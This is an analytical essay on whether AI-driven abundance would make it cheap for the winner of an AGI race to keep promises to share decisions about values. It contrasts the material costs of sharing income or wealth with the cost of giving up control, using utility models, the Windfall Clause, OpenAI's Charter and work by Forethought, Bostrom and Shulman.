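# Whether abundance from AI makes promises to share decisions about values cheap to keep

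## What is promised and what keeping it could cost

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and most of them describe their goal as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whoever controls such systems will have to decide what to use them for, and that decision soon raises questions people have never agreed on, such as what makes a life good, whether animals or digital minds count, and what to do with the resources of space.

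In one family of proposals, the first developers would build AGI for a limited purpose, use it to make the world safe, and leave questions about values for later, when everyone can help answer them. The rest of the world would have to rely on a promise to share those decisions, because by then one party may be strong enough to make them alone. Some people expect the promise to be easy to keep, since AI will make that party so rich that it would lose almost nothing by sharing. Others reply that sharing decisions means giving up control, which does not become less valuable to a party as it grows richer.

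### Settling values later

The best-known version of the plan comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who call the period of postponed judgment the "long reflection". Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity, which is excerpted in the online commentary *What is existential security*. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction, or of permanent collapse or tyranny, is low and stays low. People then work out what kind of future is best, during the long reflection, and build it only afterward.

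MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, while nobody settles the stars or otherwise commits civilisation to one direction. MacAskill argues that such a delay, in a future of billions of years, is like a person taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career. The main reason to wait is that people have been badly wrong about ethics before. Aristotle thought about ethics as hard as anyone and still defended slavery, and people today are probably making equally bad mistakes.

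AI safety researchers discussed a more technical version in the late 2010s. Using AGI to bring about an excellent future is a very hard problem, and a mistake could be permanent. Getting a system to do one limited task safely should be easier. So the first developers would use their AGI only to make sure that nobody else could destroy the world with AGI, and humanity would then take its time working out the rest.

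Both versions need somebody to keep the peace for a very long time. Ord calculates that if existential risk settled at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. That is as long as MacAskill's ten-thousand-year reflection, which humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of completing at that rate. Someone has to push the risk much lower and hold it there. Ord expects norms and institutions to do this, and many countries might run the institutions jointly from the start. But if one party has come out of the AI race far ahead of everyone else, the institutions and the reflection can continue only as long as that party allows them to.

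### The winner's position

Here, the winner is the company, state, group or person that ends the AI race able to impose its choices on others. It holds a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep doing so. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, describes how a project could get there. The project that builds AGI first decides whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing the models or handing them to political leaders, but, Forethought writes, "that would be the project's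 choice".

Forethought calls the scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how far one project can manage without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely winner, because its government can watch it and take it over. If several parties stay roughly level, there is no winner in this sense, and the promise matters less because each can hold the others to a bargain.

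The process that produces a winner would probably also create abundance, meaning an economy many times larger than today's in which AI and robots do most of the work. So the party that has to keep the promise would be richer than anyone has ever been.

Economists call this difficulty time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent when someone has good reason to adopt it now but will have good reason to abandon it later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Suppose a man needs help moving house on Saturday and promises his friends that he will help each of them in turn. On Friday he has good reason to make the promise, because he needs their help. By Sunday he has moved, and keeping the promise would only take up his weekends. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that governments have the same problem. A government that is free to choose the best policy afresh each year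 can do worse than one that must follow a rule, because people foresee its later choices and act on them.

A promise to share decisions about the future earns goodwill while the race to AGI is on. Rivals may race less desperately, governments may hold off, and uneasy employees may stay. Once the race is over, the winner has already had these benefits, and its temptation to break the promise is whatever it would gain by doing so. States could do some of the deliberating earlier by agreeing on what AGI may be used for before anyone deploys it. The promise would then have less to cover, but the state that deploys AGI would still have to convince the others that it was keeping to the agreement.

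### Income, shares and votes

"Everyone will benefit" can mean three things. It may mean a minimum income, a fixed amount of goods and services that every person receives whatever else happens. This takes a smaller fraction of output as the economy grows, so a minimum income that costs a tenth of all output costs a hundredth once output is ten times larger. It may mean a share, say a fifth of all wealth, which grows in proportion to the economy. Or it may mean a binding say in decisions. The long reflection requires this third kind of benefit, through shared deliberation, a process in which many parties settle what the future should be used for and the winner has to accept the result. People who take part hold decision rights, the recognised authority to make a given choice.

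A winner could give everyone a large income, or a fifth of everything, and still decide alone what happens to the world. But the winner could hardly share those decisions and be sure of keeping the money, because people with a binding say over everything could vote to give it to themselves.

Public statements tend not to separate promises about wealth from promises about decisions. In *Our principles*, published in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), offers "universal prosperity" without specifying an income or a share, and suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models. He says more about decisions, arguing that the important ones about AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to AI laboratories, but he specifies no assembly, voting rule or date. He also expects the principles themselves to change, and promises to be open about when and why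 they do. That is honest, and it is also what one would expect from someone who makes a promise knowing that circumstances will change.

Forethought's preferred arrangement separates sharing wealth from sharing power. A coalition of democracies builds AGI, and countries outside it receive large benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty, but the authoritarian governments among them would get little formal power. Coalition members vote under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. The arrangement fixes each country's voting weight in advance because, after AGI, a country could multiply its population very quickly with digital citizens or with children raised by robots. Under one person, one vote, that would increase its share of the vote. Unless someone has planned for this kind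 of dilution, a say in decisions that looks secure today may be worth little in a much richer world.

### A promise of money and a promise about conduct

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Under it, an AI company promises to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits it could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The share it donates rises with profits, up to half of each additional dollar. The company signs before anyone has a serious prospect of such profits, so the promise costs little in expectation when it is made.

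Even so, some of the price may fall due before the race is over. Take an investment that would return 20 per cent before tax. Corporate tax at 25 per cent takes five points of that, the clause at its top rate takes ten if the donation earns no tax relief, and the investor keeps five. Investors who see this coming will prefer companies that have not signed, which makes a signatory a less likely winner. There is also the matter of who enforces the contract. A court can hold a very rich company to its word, but it is much less clear that a court could do the same to a company with a decisive strategic advantage. (OpenAI once made a money promise of its own, a cap on its investors' returns, and later dropped it.)

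OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, and the parties would work out the details case by case. OpenAI would be behind when the promise applied, and keeping it would mean giving up its remaining chance of winning, not a sum of money. OpenAI also judges whether the leading project is value-aligned, and could use that judgment to avoid yielding. If OpenAI itself were ahead, the Charter has only a broader commitment to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid concentrating power unduly.

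In late June 2026, the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise to step aside. The promise has some legal backing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which cleared the way for OpenAI to restructure its for-profit arm, requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. But a duty to publish the Charter is weaker than a duty to act on it, and the agreement does not specify when OpenAI would have to help a rival.

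Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the Charter with OpenAI's April principles, found no mention of stepping aside in the new text, and concluded that OpenAI would no longer do it. That goes a little too far, since Altman did not retract the old sentence, but in a policy agenda that June OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. By September Altman was discussing a different kind of promise. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported that Altman expected a joint plan on safety with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, possibly including a slowdown, though it was unclear how the companies would monitor one another. A joint slowdown would let the companies keep their competitive positions, whereas the Charter's promise would require OpenAI to give up its own.

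### Two kinds of cost

Keeping any of these promises has two costs for the winner. The material cost is the wealth or consumption it gives up. The control cost is what it loses, by its own values, when others can decide outcomes differently from how it would. For example, if a winner wants the other planets left as wilderness but the participants in a shared deliberation vote to cover them with cities, the winner may lose what it cares about most, even if it is extremely rich.

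Control cost depends on how much the winner and the others disagree. It is zero where the others would have chosen the same thing. It can be negative for a winner who doubts its own judgment and expects the deliberation to correct it, and the long reflection would be easiest to bring about under such a winner. A winner sure of its values has no such reason to wait for others' opinions.

The cost of a minimum income is almost entirely material. The cost of a share is also material at first, but people who hold a large enough share can buy factories and computing power, which give them some ability to frustrate the winner's plans. The winner's loss from granting a binding say, or from keeping the Charter's promise to help a rival, is almost entirely a loss of control.

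Put both costs on the winner's own scale of better and worse, and write *W* for its wealth, *M* for the material cost and *C* for the control cost. Before any penalty or pang of conscience, the temptation to renege is then

*T*(*W*) = *M*(*W*) + *C*(*W*).

The argument from abundance is mainly about the material cost, *M*, which may well shrink towards nothing as wealth, *W*, grows. But that makes a promise cheap only if the cost in control, *C*, is small to begin with or shrinks as well. *C* might instead stay the same or grow, since a richer civilisation can do more with every decision it takes. The effect of growing wealth on each cost therefore has to be examined separately.

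## The case that abundance makes the promise cheap

The argument from abundance starts from the fact that the same gift is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) apply this to the economy that might follow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Under the heading "Cornucopia", they argue that a small fraction of such an economy's output could "nearly max out many values that have diminishing returns in resources".

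Aims of this kind are resource-satiable, which means a limited amount of resources meets them almost fully and anything more adds little. Ending hunger and vaccinating every child are examples. With a linear value, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, so no amount is ever enough. Someone has a linear value if they want as many happy people as possible to exist and care about each additional one as much as the last.

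### Six doublings

Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would give every human being $40,000 a year, plus excellent health care and entertainment. The world had about 7.6 billion people when they wrote, so the income alone would cost $304 trillion a year, which is 5 per cent of about $6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings.

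No tax could have paid for this in 2017, because it would have cost more than twice the world's output, even on the larger measure. After output doubles six times, a modest tax would cover it, and after twelve doublings it would cost less than 0.1 per cent of output.

Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two hundred years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once machines match human intelligence. By their figures, giving five per cent is half the average rate among the ten richest Americans.

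If a much meaner winner will part with only a tenth of 1 per cent, giving everyone the same $40,000 requires an economy another fifty times larger, which takes fewer than six more doublings. Each time the share given away halves, one more doubling makes up for it. If the economy doubles every year, the poor wait less than six years longer under a very stingy winner than under a fairly generous one. The argument is strong because its defenders can be quite pessimistic about the winner's character, as long as they are optimistic about growth.

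They cannot be pessimistic without limit, because no amount of growth turns a gift of nothing into something.

### Anything above zero

Bostrom and colleagues build a norm on that exception, which they call epsilon-magnanimity after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity greater than zero. If a poor state spends 0.1 per cent of its output on foreign aid rather than nothing, it makes little difference to the world because the sum is small. If a state is so rich that 0.1 per cent would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, it matters enormously that it gives 0.1 per cent rather than nothing, but it may matter rather little whether it gives 0.1 per cent or 10. They argue that raising the general level of altruism may be more important today, but that in a world of abundance the priority is to minimise the chance that the level ends up at exactly zero.

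They also apply the idea to something other than income. In their example, a social planner cares mostly about what consumers want and only a little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the country grows richer, the price of meat matters less to consumers, and eventually even the planner's slight concern for animals is enough to justify a law against factory farming. A planner who cared more about animals would pass the law sooner, and only one who did not care at all would never pass it.

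A promise made before the end of the AI race could survive in the same way. The winner needs only some remaining reason to keep its word, such as a slightly uneasy conscience, even if it is neither kind nor especially honest. Growth will eventually make the promise cost less than the winner would give up for that reason. If the winner would give up 1 per cent of its wealth to avoid feeling like a liar, it will keep any promise that costs less than that.

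Bostrom and colleagues offer several reasons why a powerful actor might have even this much concern for others and want a future that meets the norm. Many people alive today have modest wants that go unmet only because resources are short, and they would rank such a future highly. Actors who are unsure about ethics also have a reason, since one way to handle that uncertainty is to imagine a "moral parliament" in which each moral theory holds seats according to how likely it seems to be true. If a theory with few seats favors something that requires giving up almost nothing, there is little reason to refuse it. And some actors simply want to be generous, or at least, as the three put it, "to not be a complete jerk".

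These are reasons to want the norm, which Bostrom and colleagues present as a standard for judging policies, not a forecast that the powerful will meet it. They describe two ways of securing it. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or a single, extremely powerful actor could itself be epsilon-magnanimous. The second way involves no sharing of decisions, since a ruler who decided everything alone could satisfy the norm by spending a thousandth of the world's output on everybody else's welfare.

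The norm applies only to resource-satiable values that have at least a little support, meet "no direct opposition", and compete with more strongly supported values "only via resource constraints". For example, a winner who wants giant telescopes and a population that wants good hospitals compete only while there is too little steel and labour for both. The factory-farming example also satisfies the condition, because consumers want meat and have no wish for the animals to suffer. Bostrom and colleagues add that advanced technology could remove this conflict by producing meat without animals.

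One group might want people to be allowed to create digital minds that can feel pain, while another wants this to happen nowhere. Making both groups a thousand times richer would not bring them closer to agreement, because a lack of money did not cause their disagreement. Many of the questions that people hope to settle through a long reflection are like this, and the cornucopia argument was not meant to cover them.

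### What each promise costs a richer winner

Abundance does not make every promise cheap to keep, even among promises about wealth. The cost depends on what the winner has promised and on how quickly additional wealth loses value to the winner as it grows richer. Economists describe the second factor with a utility function, which assigns a number to how much someone values a given amount of wealth.

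Start with logarithmic utility, where the value of wealth *W* is ln *W*. Under this rule every doubling is worth the same amount, ln 2 or about 0.69, whether it takes the winner from ten units to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Let *W* be the yearly output that the winner commands, and suppose it has promised everyone a minimum income with a total bill of *A*. Keeping the promise costs it

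*M* = ln *W* − ln(*W* − *A*) = −ln(1 − *A*/*W*),

which is very close to *A*/*W* when the bill is small compared with the winner's wealth. For the $304 trillion bill and an output of $6 quadrillion, the cost is about 0.05. It falls to 0.005 when output is ten times larger, and goes on falling towards zero for as long as the economy grows. On this promise the argument from abundance is simply right.

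Now suppose that the winner has promised a share *s* of everything. It keeps (1 − *s*)*W*, so the cost is

*M* = ln *W* − ln[(1 − *s*)*W*] = −ln(1 − *s*).

Wealth no longer appears in the formula, so giving up half is a loss of 0.69 whether the world is poor, rich or spread across the galaxy. Giving up a fifth is always a loss of 0.22, and giving up a hundredth a loss of 0.01. The loss from giving up a small share is therefore small, but it was just as small before the economy grew. Growth makes the share far more valuable to the people who receive it, but it doesn't make the winner more willing to give it up.

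Other utility functions give different results. With −1/*W*, the value of extra wealth falls faster than under the logarithm, and utility approaches a ceiling of zero. Giving up a share *s* then lowers the winner's utility by *s*/(1 − *s*) divided by *W*, so the loss from giving up half is 1/*W*, which shrinks toward zero as wealth grows. With linear utility the loss is *sW*, which grows without limit. The square root of *W* lies between the linear and logarithmic cases. The table shows how much utility the winner loses by giving up a minimum of one unit in total, or half of everything, when its wealth is 100 units and when it is 10,000. Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

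| Value of wealth *W* | Minimum, at 100 | Minimum, at 10,000 | Half, at 100 | Half, at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* (linear) | 1 | 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| √*W* | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.9 | 29 |
| ln *W* | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1/*W* | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

As wealth grows, giving up a fixed minimum becomes a smaller sacrifice for any winner that values each additional unit of wealth less than the last. For a winner with linear utility, the sacrifice stays the same in absolute terms but becomes a smaller fraction of what it has. Giving up a fixed share becomes a smaller sacrifice only if the value of additional wealth falls faster than it does under logarithmic utility. Under logarithmic utility the sacrifice stays the same, and if the value falls more slowly, the sacrifice grows.

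Economists often express the speed of satiation as a single number, γ (gamma), which is 0 for linear utility, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/*W*. As wealth grows, the utility the winner loses by guaranteeing a minimum changes in proportion to *W*<sup>−γ</sup>, and the utility lost by giving up a share changes in proportion to *W*<sup>1−γ</sup>. The loss from a share therefore shrinks with wealth if the winner's γ is above 1 and grows if it is below 1. Whether γ is above or below 1 is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

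A minimum income also becomes cheap relative to *W* only if it stays fixed. Suppose a parliament raises the basic income every year in line with output, as voters might well demand once they see how rich the winner has become. The bill *A* then grows as fast as *W*, so *A*/*W* never falls and the minimum is in effect a fixed share of *W*.

Population growth can have the same effect. The cost of a basic income is the income per person times the number of people, and digital minds could multiply very quickly by copying themselves. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a welfare state that supports every child would soon collapse if parents could create any number of digital children. They discuss, as one remedy, requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money to support it. While the economy is growing, society could also allow some births without this money, as long as the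 population grew no faster than output. But if the population grew as fast as output, the cost of a basic income would too, and abundance would not make it any more affordable for the winner.

Neither formula measures how much someone gives up by granting others a binding vote, because that depends on what the voters later decide and is not a known sum or fraction.

### The same deal before and after the race

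The case so far applies after someone has won the AI race. Before the race ends, nobody knows who will win, which makes sharing more attractive to everyone. Bostrom and colleagues note that most actors value extra wealth less the more they have, so nearly all of them would gain from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the proceeds of superintelligence.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example of such a scheme for the United States and China. In the example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1, and each is equally likely to win. They can instead agree now to take 5,000 units each. (Forethought and finm, evidently the researcher Fin Moorhouse, presented the paper on a forum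 in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026).)

Both countries have logarithmic utility, so they care about the order of magnitude of what they control. Each would value the race, with its even odds of 10,000 or 1, as much as a guaranteed 100, which is the square root of the two outcomes multiplied together. Signing guarantees each side 5,000, fifty times as much, and so raises its utility by ln 50, or about 3.9.

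After the race ends, one side finds that it could seize the other's half. Doing so would take it from 5,000 units to 10,000, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69. This temptation to renege is less than a fifth of what each side gained by signing, which gives some reason to hope that promises will hold.

This should be only limited comfort, because the two numbers apply at different times. When the countries sign, the deal protects each of them against losing, since a loser would have 5,000 units instead of 1. That protection is worth 8.5 to a country that loses, while a country that wins is 0.69 worse off under the deal. The average of the two is the 3.9 gain that made the deal attractive. Once a country has won, only the loss remains, so the 3.9 gives it no reason to keep to the agreement, unless it honours agreements because it once benefited from making them.

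In this example, greater abundance makes the promise much more attractive to give but no easier to keep. If the winner gets a million units instead of 10,000 and the loser still gets 1, the race is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 1,000 units. The deal is worth 500,000, so signing it gains each side ln 500, or 6.2. The temptation to break it afterwards is still 0.69.

These results depend on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Countries with utility −1/*W* are so averse to risk that the gamble is worth only about 2 units to them. Signing raises their utility by about 0.5, and the winner would later gain only 0.0001 by breaking the deal. This case best supports the argument from abundance. For countries with linear utility, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal, so they would not sign. If they had signed anyway, the winner would gain the full 5,000 units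 by breaking the deal.

The surplus from a deal also depends on each side's chance of winning. When the chances are even, a deal leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 units after giving both countries the minimum they would accept. That surplus falls to about 6,000 when one side has a 90 per cent chance, and to 879 at 99 per cent. In the 99 per cent case, the favourite would demand at least 91 per cent of everything, while the underdog would accept roughly 0.01 per cent. Both sides would accept an equal split only if each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

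Forethought shows that the surplus shrinks, on average, the longer the two sides wait to make a deal. If both sides form their estimates sensibly, they cannot predict which way the odds will move next, but a move away from even odds destroys more surplus than an equal move back would restore. The underdog can compensate the favourite for dealing now with part of the surplus they would lose, on average, by waiting, so in theory both should prefer to sign as early as they can.

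That helps get a promise made, but Forethought recognises that a party confident of taking most resources by defecting would have a strong reason to defect, and that damage to its reputation would not deter it. The deal also gives each country control of half the resources without requiring the two to agree on what anybody should use them for, so it is closer to a promise of a share than to a promise to deliberate together.

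### Who argues this way, and about what

Most people who make the argument have money in mind. In a June 2024 podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, 80,000 Hours asked the researcher Carl Shulman about people who could no longer earn a living once AI did all the work. Shulman answered that governments already redistribute a noticeable part of national output, and that government spending in some countries is around half of it. If output grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing at the same rate, people would on average be hundreds of times richer.

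Shulman's energy estimates show where such figures come from. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use. Capturing 5 or 10 per cent of it would supply about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, each person's share could power 50,000 artificial minds working day and night. Resources from the rest of the solar system would multiply this many times.

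Shulman also gives a reason that the utility formulas leave out. Redistribution today reduces what there is to share, because high taxes on wages and investment discourage work and saving. Bostrom and colleagues likewise think a basic income in the present economy could greatly reduce the supply of labour. But if machines do the work, and industry expands until natural resources are the only limit, a government can auction the rights to those resources while discouraging hardly any economic activity. Sharing then costs the winner little more than what it hands over. This lowers the material cost of both a share and a minimum, though it cannot bring the cost of a share below the figures in the table, which already assume no waste.

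Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, gave the simplest version of the argument. He said that redistributing perhaps 1 per cent of world output fairly evenly might let everyone live in luxury, so whoever held power would need only a little charity to do it, "because it's trivially cheap". But he immediately added that how power would be distributed was a separate, open question, and Shulman agreed that it could go badly.

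In a democracy, Shulman expects voters to insist on sharing, because someone who could earn $500,000 a year by working would vote to receive $100 million a year from the nation's resources instead. In some oil states, by contrast, a small elite already takes most of the revenue, and a dictator with automated police and soldiers would no longer need the population for taxes or defence. Shulman's optimism about income applies to people who still have some political influence, or whose rulers are willing to spend a modest part of the country's wealth on them. The first group gets the money because it has kept some power, so only the second group relies entirely on the promise being cheap to keep.

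Shulman stressed that a fast transition could concentrate power suddenly, and urged those with influence today to make deals while they still have it. For example, the Netherlands makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and Shulman thinks it should be asking the United States for assurances, perhaps by treaty, that it will get a fair part of the benefits. The Dutch would have little need for a treaty if sharing were so easy that the United States would do it anyway.

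Shulman does mention one concession other than money, which is letting people leave. Even a harsh regime might lose little by allowing this, and emigrants could move to places that are both very rich and more humane. Leaving gives people a choice about who governs them, but no say over what the regime does with the territory and resources it keeps.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which predicts that AI will freeze inequality in place because nobody will be able to rise through work any more. Even this forecast is compatible with the cornucopia argument. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the world may become so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, lets the poor live like kings. Slight altruism among the very rich would be enough to prevent poverty. The main concern in the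 No Set Gauge essay is that ordinary people would lose any chance of affecting the wider world, which a larger income would not restore.

Astral Codex Ten is more hopeful, partly because there is so much to share. The galaxy has some 400 billion stars, more than 130 million for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires, and it is hard to imagine what personal use anyone could have for the last hundred million. To keep a few people from owning nearly everything, Astral Codex Ten would first try to push AI companies back towards OpenAI's structure of around 2020, which capped investors' returns and sent any further profits to a nonprofit. Campaigning for a wealth tax now seems less promising, since powerful people are already fighting for one and losing. But a democratic government would probably tax extreme wealth after the transition, so another way to help is to keep the government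 democratic. Sharing wealth this way depends on who holds power, so it could matter a great deal whether companies build their AI systems to obey the company or the state when the two conflict.

Some participants in online discussions of AI extend the argument to power itself. They claim that seizing control becomes less appealing as people come closer to satisfying their selfish wants, so a society rich enough to make everyone comfortable should see fewer attempts to seize control. They sometimes cite Norway, which stayed democratic as it grew rich on oil. Bostrom and colleagues also think it plausible that typical individuals have diminishing utility in power as well as in wealth.

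The reasoning is sound for people who value extra wealth much less as they get richer. Suppose that a faction has 100 units of wealth and is considering a coup that would leave it with 10,000 units if it succeeded and 1 if it failed. With linear utility, the faction should try once its chance of success passes about 1 per cent. With logarithmic utility, it should wait for a 50 per cent chance. With utility −1/*W*, it should wait until it is about 99 per cent sure, because it already lives almost as well as it ever could and would lose nearly all of that if it failed. A richer faction with this last kind of utility would need an even better chance, above 99.9 per cent if it started with 1,000 units.

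However, the faction holds back because it might fail. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage has already survived the dangerous stage and can take the rest with little chance of losing what it has. Satiation makes the rest less valuable to such a winner but never makes taking it a loss, so the winner still needs some positive reason to leave it alone, such as the slight magnanimity that Bostrom and colleagues ask for.

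The calculation also assumes that the faction wants wealth for itself. People who seize power often want to decide how others live, what religion others follow or who counts as a citizen. A palace and a hundred million stars would not satisfy that wish.

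## The case that the real price is control

Economic growth can make everyone richer, but it can't give everyone a larger share of control over a decision. The shares always add up to one, so whoever holds control must give up any say that others gain. A party that holds all 100 votes in an assembly and gives away 40 has 60 left, no matter how rich the society is.

Economists call a good positional if one person can have more of it only when others have less, like a place on the podium. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that zero-sum contests over such goods become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs. The paper is about status, but if the same holds for political control, people in a very rich world would compete mostly over things that further growth cannot supply. *Extreme power concentration*, an online essay on how AI could let a few people gain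 most of the power, suggests that political and military power are closer to zero-sum than economic power.

Votes are only a rough measure of control. Under majority rule, a winner that holds all 100 votes can give away 49 and still decide everything. If it gives 51 to a single bloc that opposes it, its remaining 49 can't change any outcome. If the 51 go to individuals who vote as if tossing coins, it needs only two of them to side with it and will practically never lose. The chance that the others will overrule the winner is therefore a better measure of how much control it gives up.

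### Questions with one answer for everyone

People who disagree can often each have their own way. One town can ban cars while the next allows them. But some questions need one answer for a whole civilisation, and advanced AI would raise several of them.

The legal standing of digital minds, including whether anyone may own, copy or delete them, may be hard to settle country by country. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong regardless of their effect on the outside world, such as running a program that suffers. The program might have no face or voice to show its distress. Someone who thinks this is a crime will not be content with a ban in their own country. Separate rules could also be hard to maintain, because a country that protected digital workers might lose business to one that let companies exploit them.

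Rules on creating new beings are another example. If digital people can vote and copy themselves, a democracy has three options, according to Bostrom and colleagues. It can deny some people an equal vote, limit the creation of new people, or accept that votes will go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One version of the first option would split a parent's voting rights with each new copy or child, so that every family line kept the same total. People may reasonably prefer any of these options, but an electorate can't use all three at once.

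Another question is whether to settle distant space. A single party could decide this for everyone by launching self-replicating spacecraft, whereas leaving space wild requires everyone to hold back. The stakes are large. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> reachable stars, which could support something like 10<sup>35</sup> human lives if no other civilisation is out there.

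A winner that shares the decision on questions like these may not get the outcome it wants, and it cannot use its wealth to make up for that by making the same decision again elsewhere.

### What the winner loses

Suppose the winner gets its way for certain if it decides alone, and with probability *p* if it keeps its promise to share. Let *R* be the resources the decision governs. For simplicity, suppose also that the winner sees no value in the outcome when others overrule it. How much the winner loses by sharing then depends on what it wants control for.

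A utilitarian winner might want as many happy minds as possible, and so care about the absolute amount of resources that people use its way. If each unit used its way is worth *a*, deciding alone is worth *aR* and sharing is worth *paR* on average. The control cost is the difference,

*C* = *aR*(1 − *p*).

A traditionalist winner might want civilisation to follow its religion or customs. It cares about the fraction of the future that does so, and not about how big the future is. If it values having the whole future follow them at *b*, sharing costs it

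*C* = *b*(1 − *p*),

and *R* does not appear.

A private winner wants control only over its own life, such as where it lives and how it spends its days, so it loses nothing when the assembly votes on distant galaxies. Its expected loss from sharing control is the value it puts on running its own life, *c*, times the small chance that the assembly would interfere.

The table shows the loss for a winner with a 60 per cent chance of prevailing, when *a* is 1, *b* and *c* are both 100, and the chance of interference in a private winner's life is one in a thousand.

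| Winner | Loss when *R* is 100 | When *R* is 10,000 | When *R* is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 40 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Traditionalist | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Private | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

People who make this reply usually claim that abundance does nothing to reduce the sacrifice of giving up control. That is exactly right for the traditionalist but an understatement for the utilitarian, for whom abundance makes the sacrifice ten thousand times larger. The private winner would find the promise easy to keep even in a poor world, so abundance isn't what makes it easy.

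Suppose the traditionalist's promise also has a material cost, which is 40 when resources are 100 and falls in inverse proportion to resources. The total temptation to renege is then 80 at the start, 40.4 when resources are 10,000 and 40.004 when they are a million. Growth can remove only the material half of the temptation.

Real winners will have mixed motives, and a small utilitarian motive is enough to change the result. If a traditionalist also values each unit of resources used its way at a thousandth of a point, this adds only 0.04 to its loss of 40 when there are 100 units, but 400 when there are a million. Growth can make a tiny amount of ambition matter, just as the argument for epsilon-magnanimity relies on growth to make a tiny amount of generosity sufficient.

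A slightly uneasy conscience also helps less here than it does with money. For both the utilitarian and the traditionalist, sharing the decision loses a fraction 1 − *p* of the value of deciding alone, which is 40 per cent in this case. A winner that will give up 1 per cent of what it values to avoid feeling like a liar will keep the promise only if *p* is at least 0.99. It will therefore let others join the deliberation as long as they almost never change the result. Growth can turn 1 per cent of the money into a fortune for everyone else, but it can't improve a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing a yes-or-no decision.

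It is crude to assume that the winner gets no value when it is overruled. Let *v* be the value the winner places on the others' choice, as a fraction of the value it places on its own. The utilitarian's loss is then *aR*(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*). If *v* is 0.9, the loss at 10,000 units is 400 instead of 4,000. If the winner finds the others' choice as bad as its own is good, *v* is −1 and the loss is 8,000. In either case, the loss grows with resources. Reducing it would take a higher *p* or a higher *v*, which means some kind of agreement or compromise, as the next section discusses.

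### Promises that nobody can enforce

A promise can be worth keeping even at a large loss, if breaking it would bring a larger one. Courts make most business contracts work this way. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the arrangement that produces the most, regardless of who owned what at the start. By the same reasoning, a ruler who is bad for the economy should be able to sell power to the citizens for part of what they would gain.

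Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why such sales are rare. The state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce one against whoever controls the state. A ruler who stays in power cannot make a binding promise not to use it. If he steps down in return for a pension, the citizens' promise to keep paying isn't binding either, because he no longer has the power to enforce it.

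North and South Korea each had an income of about $770 per person in 1950. By the time Acemoglu wrote, the South had reached $12,152 and the North $1,183. In principle, the northern leaders could have reformed the economy and taken a share of the gain. Acemoglu concludes that they understood how much their system was harming the population and kept it because it served them better than the alternative.

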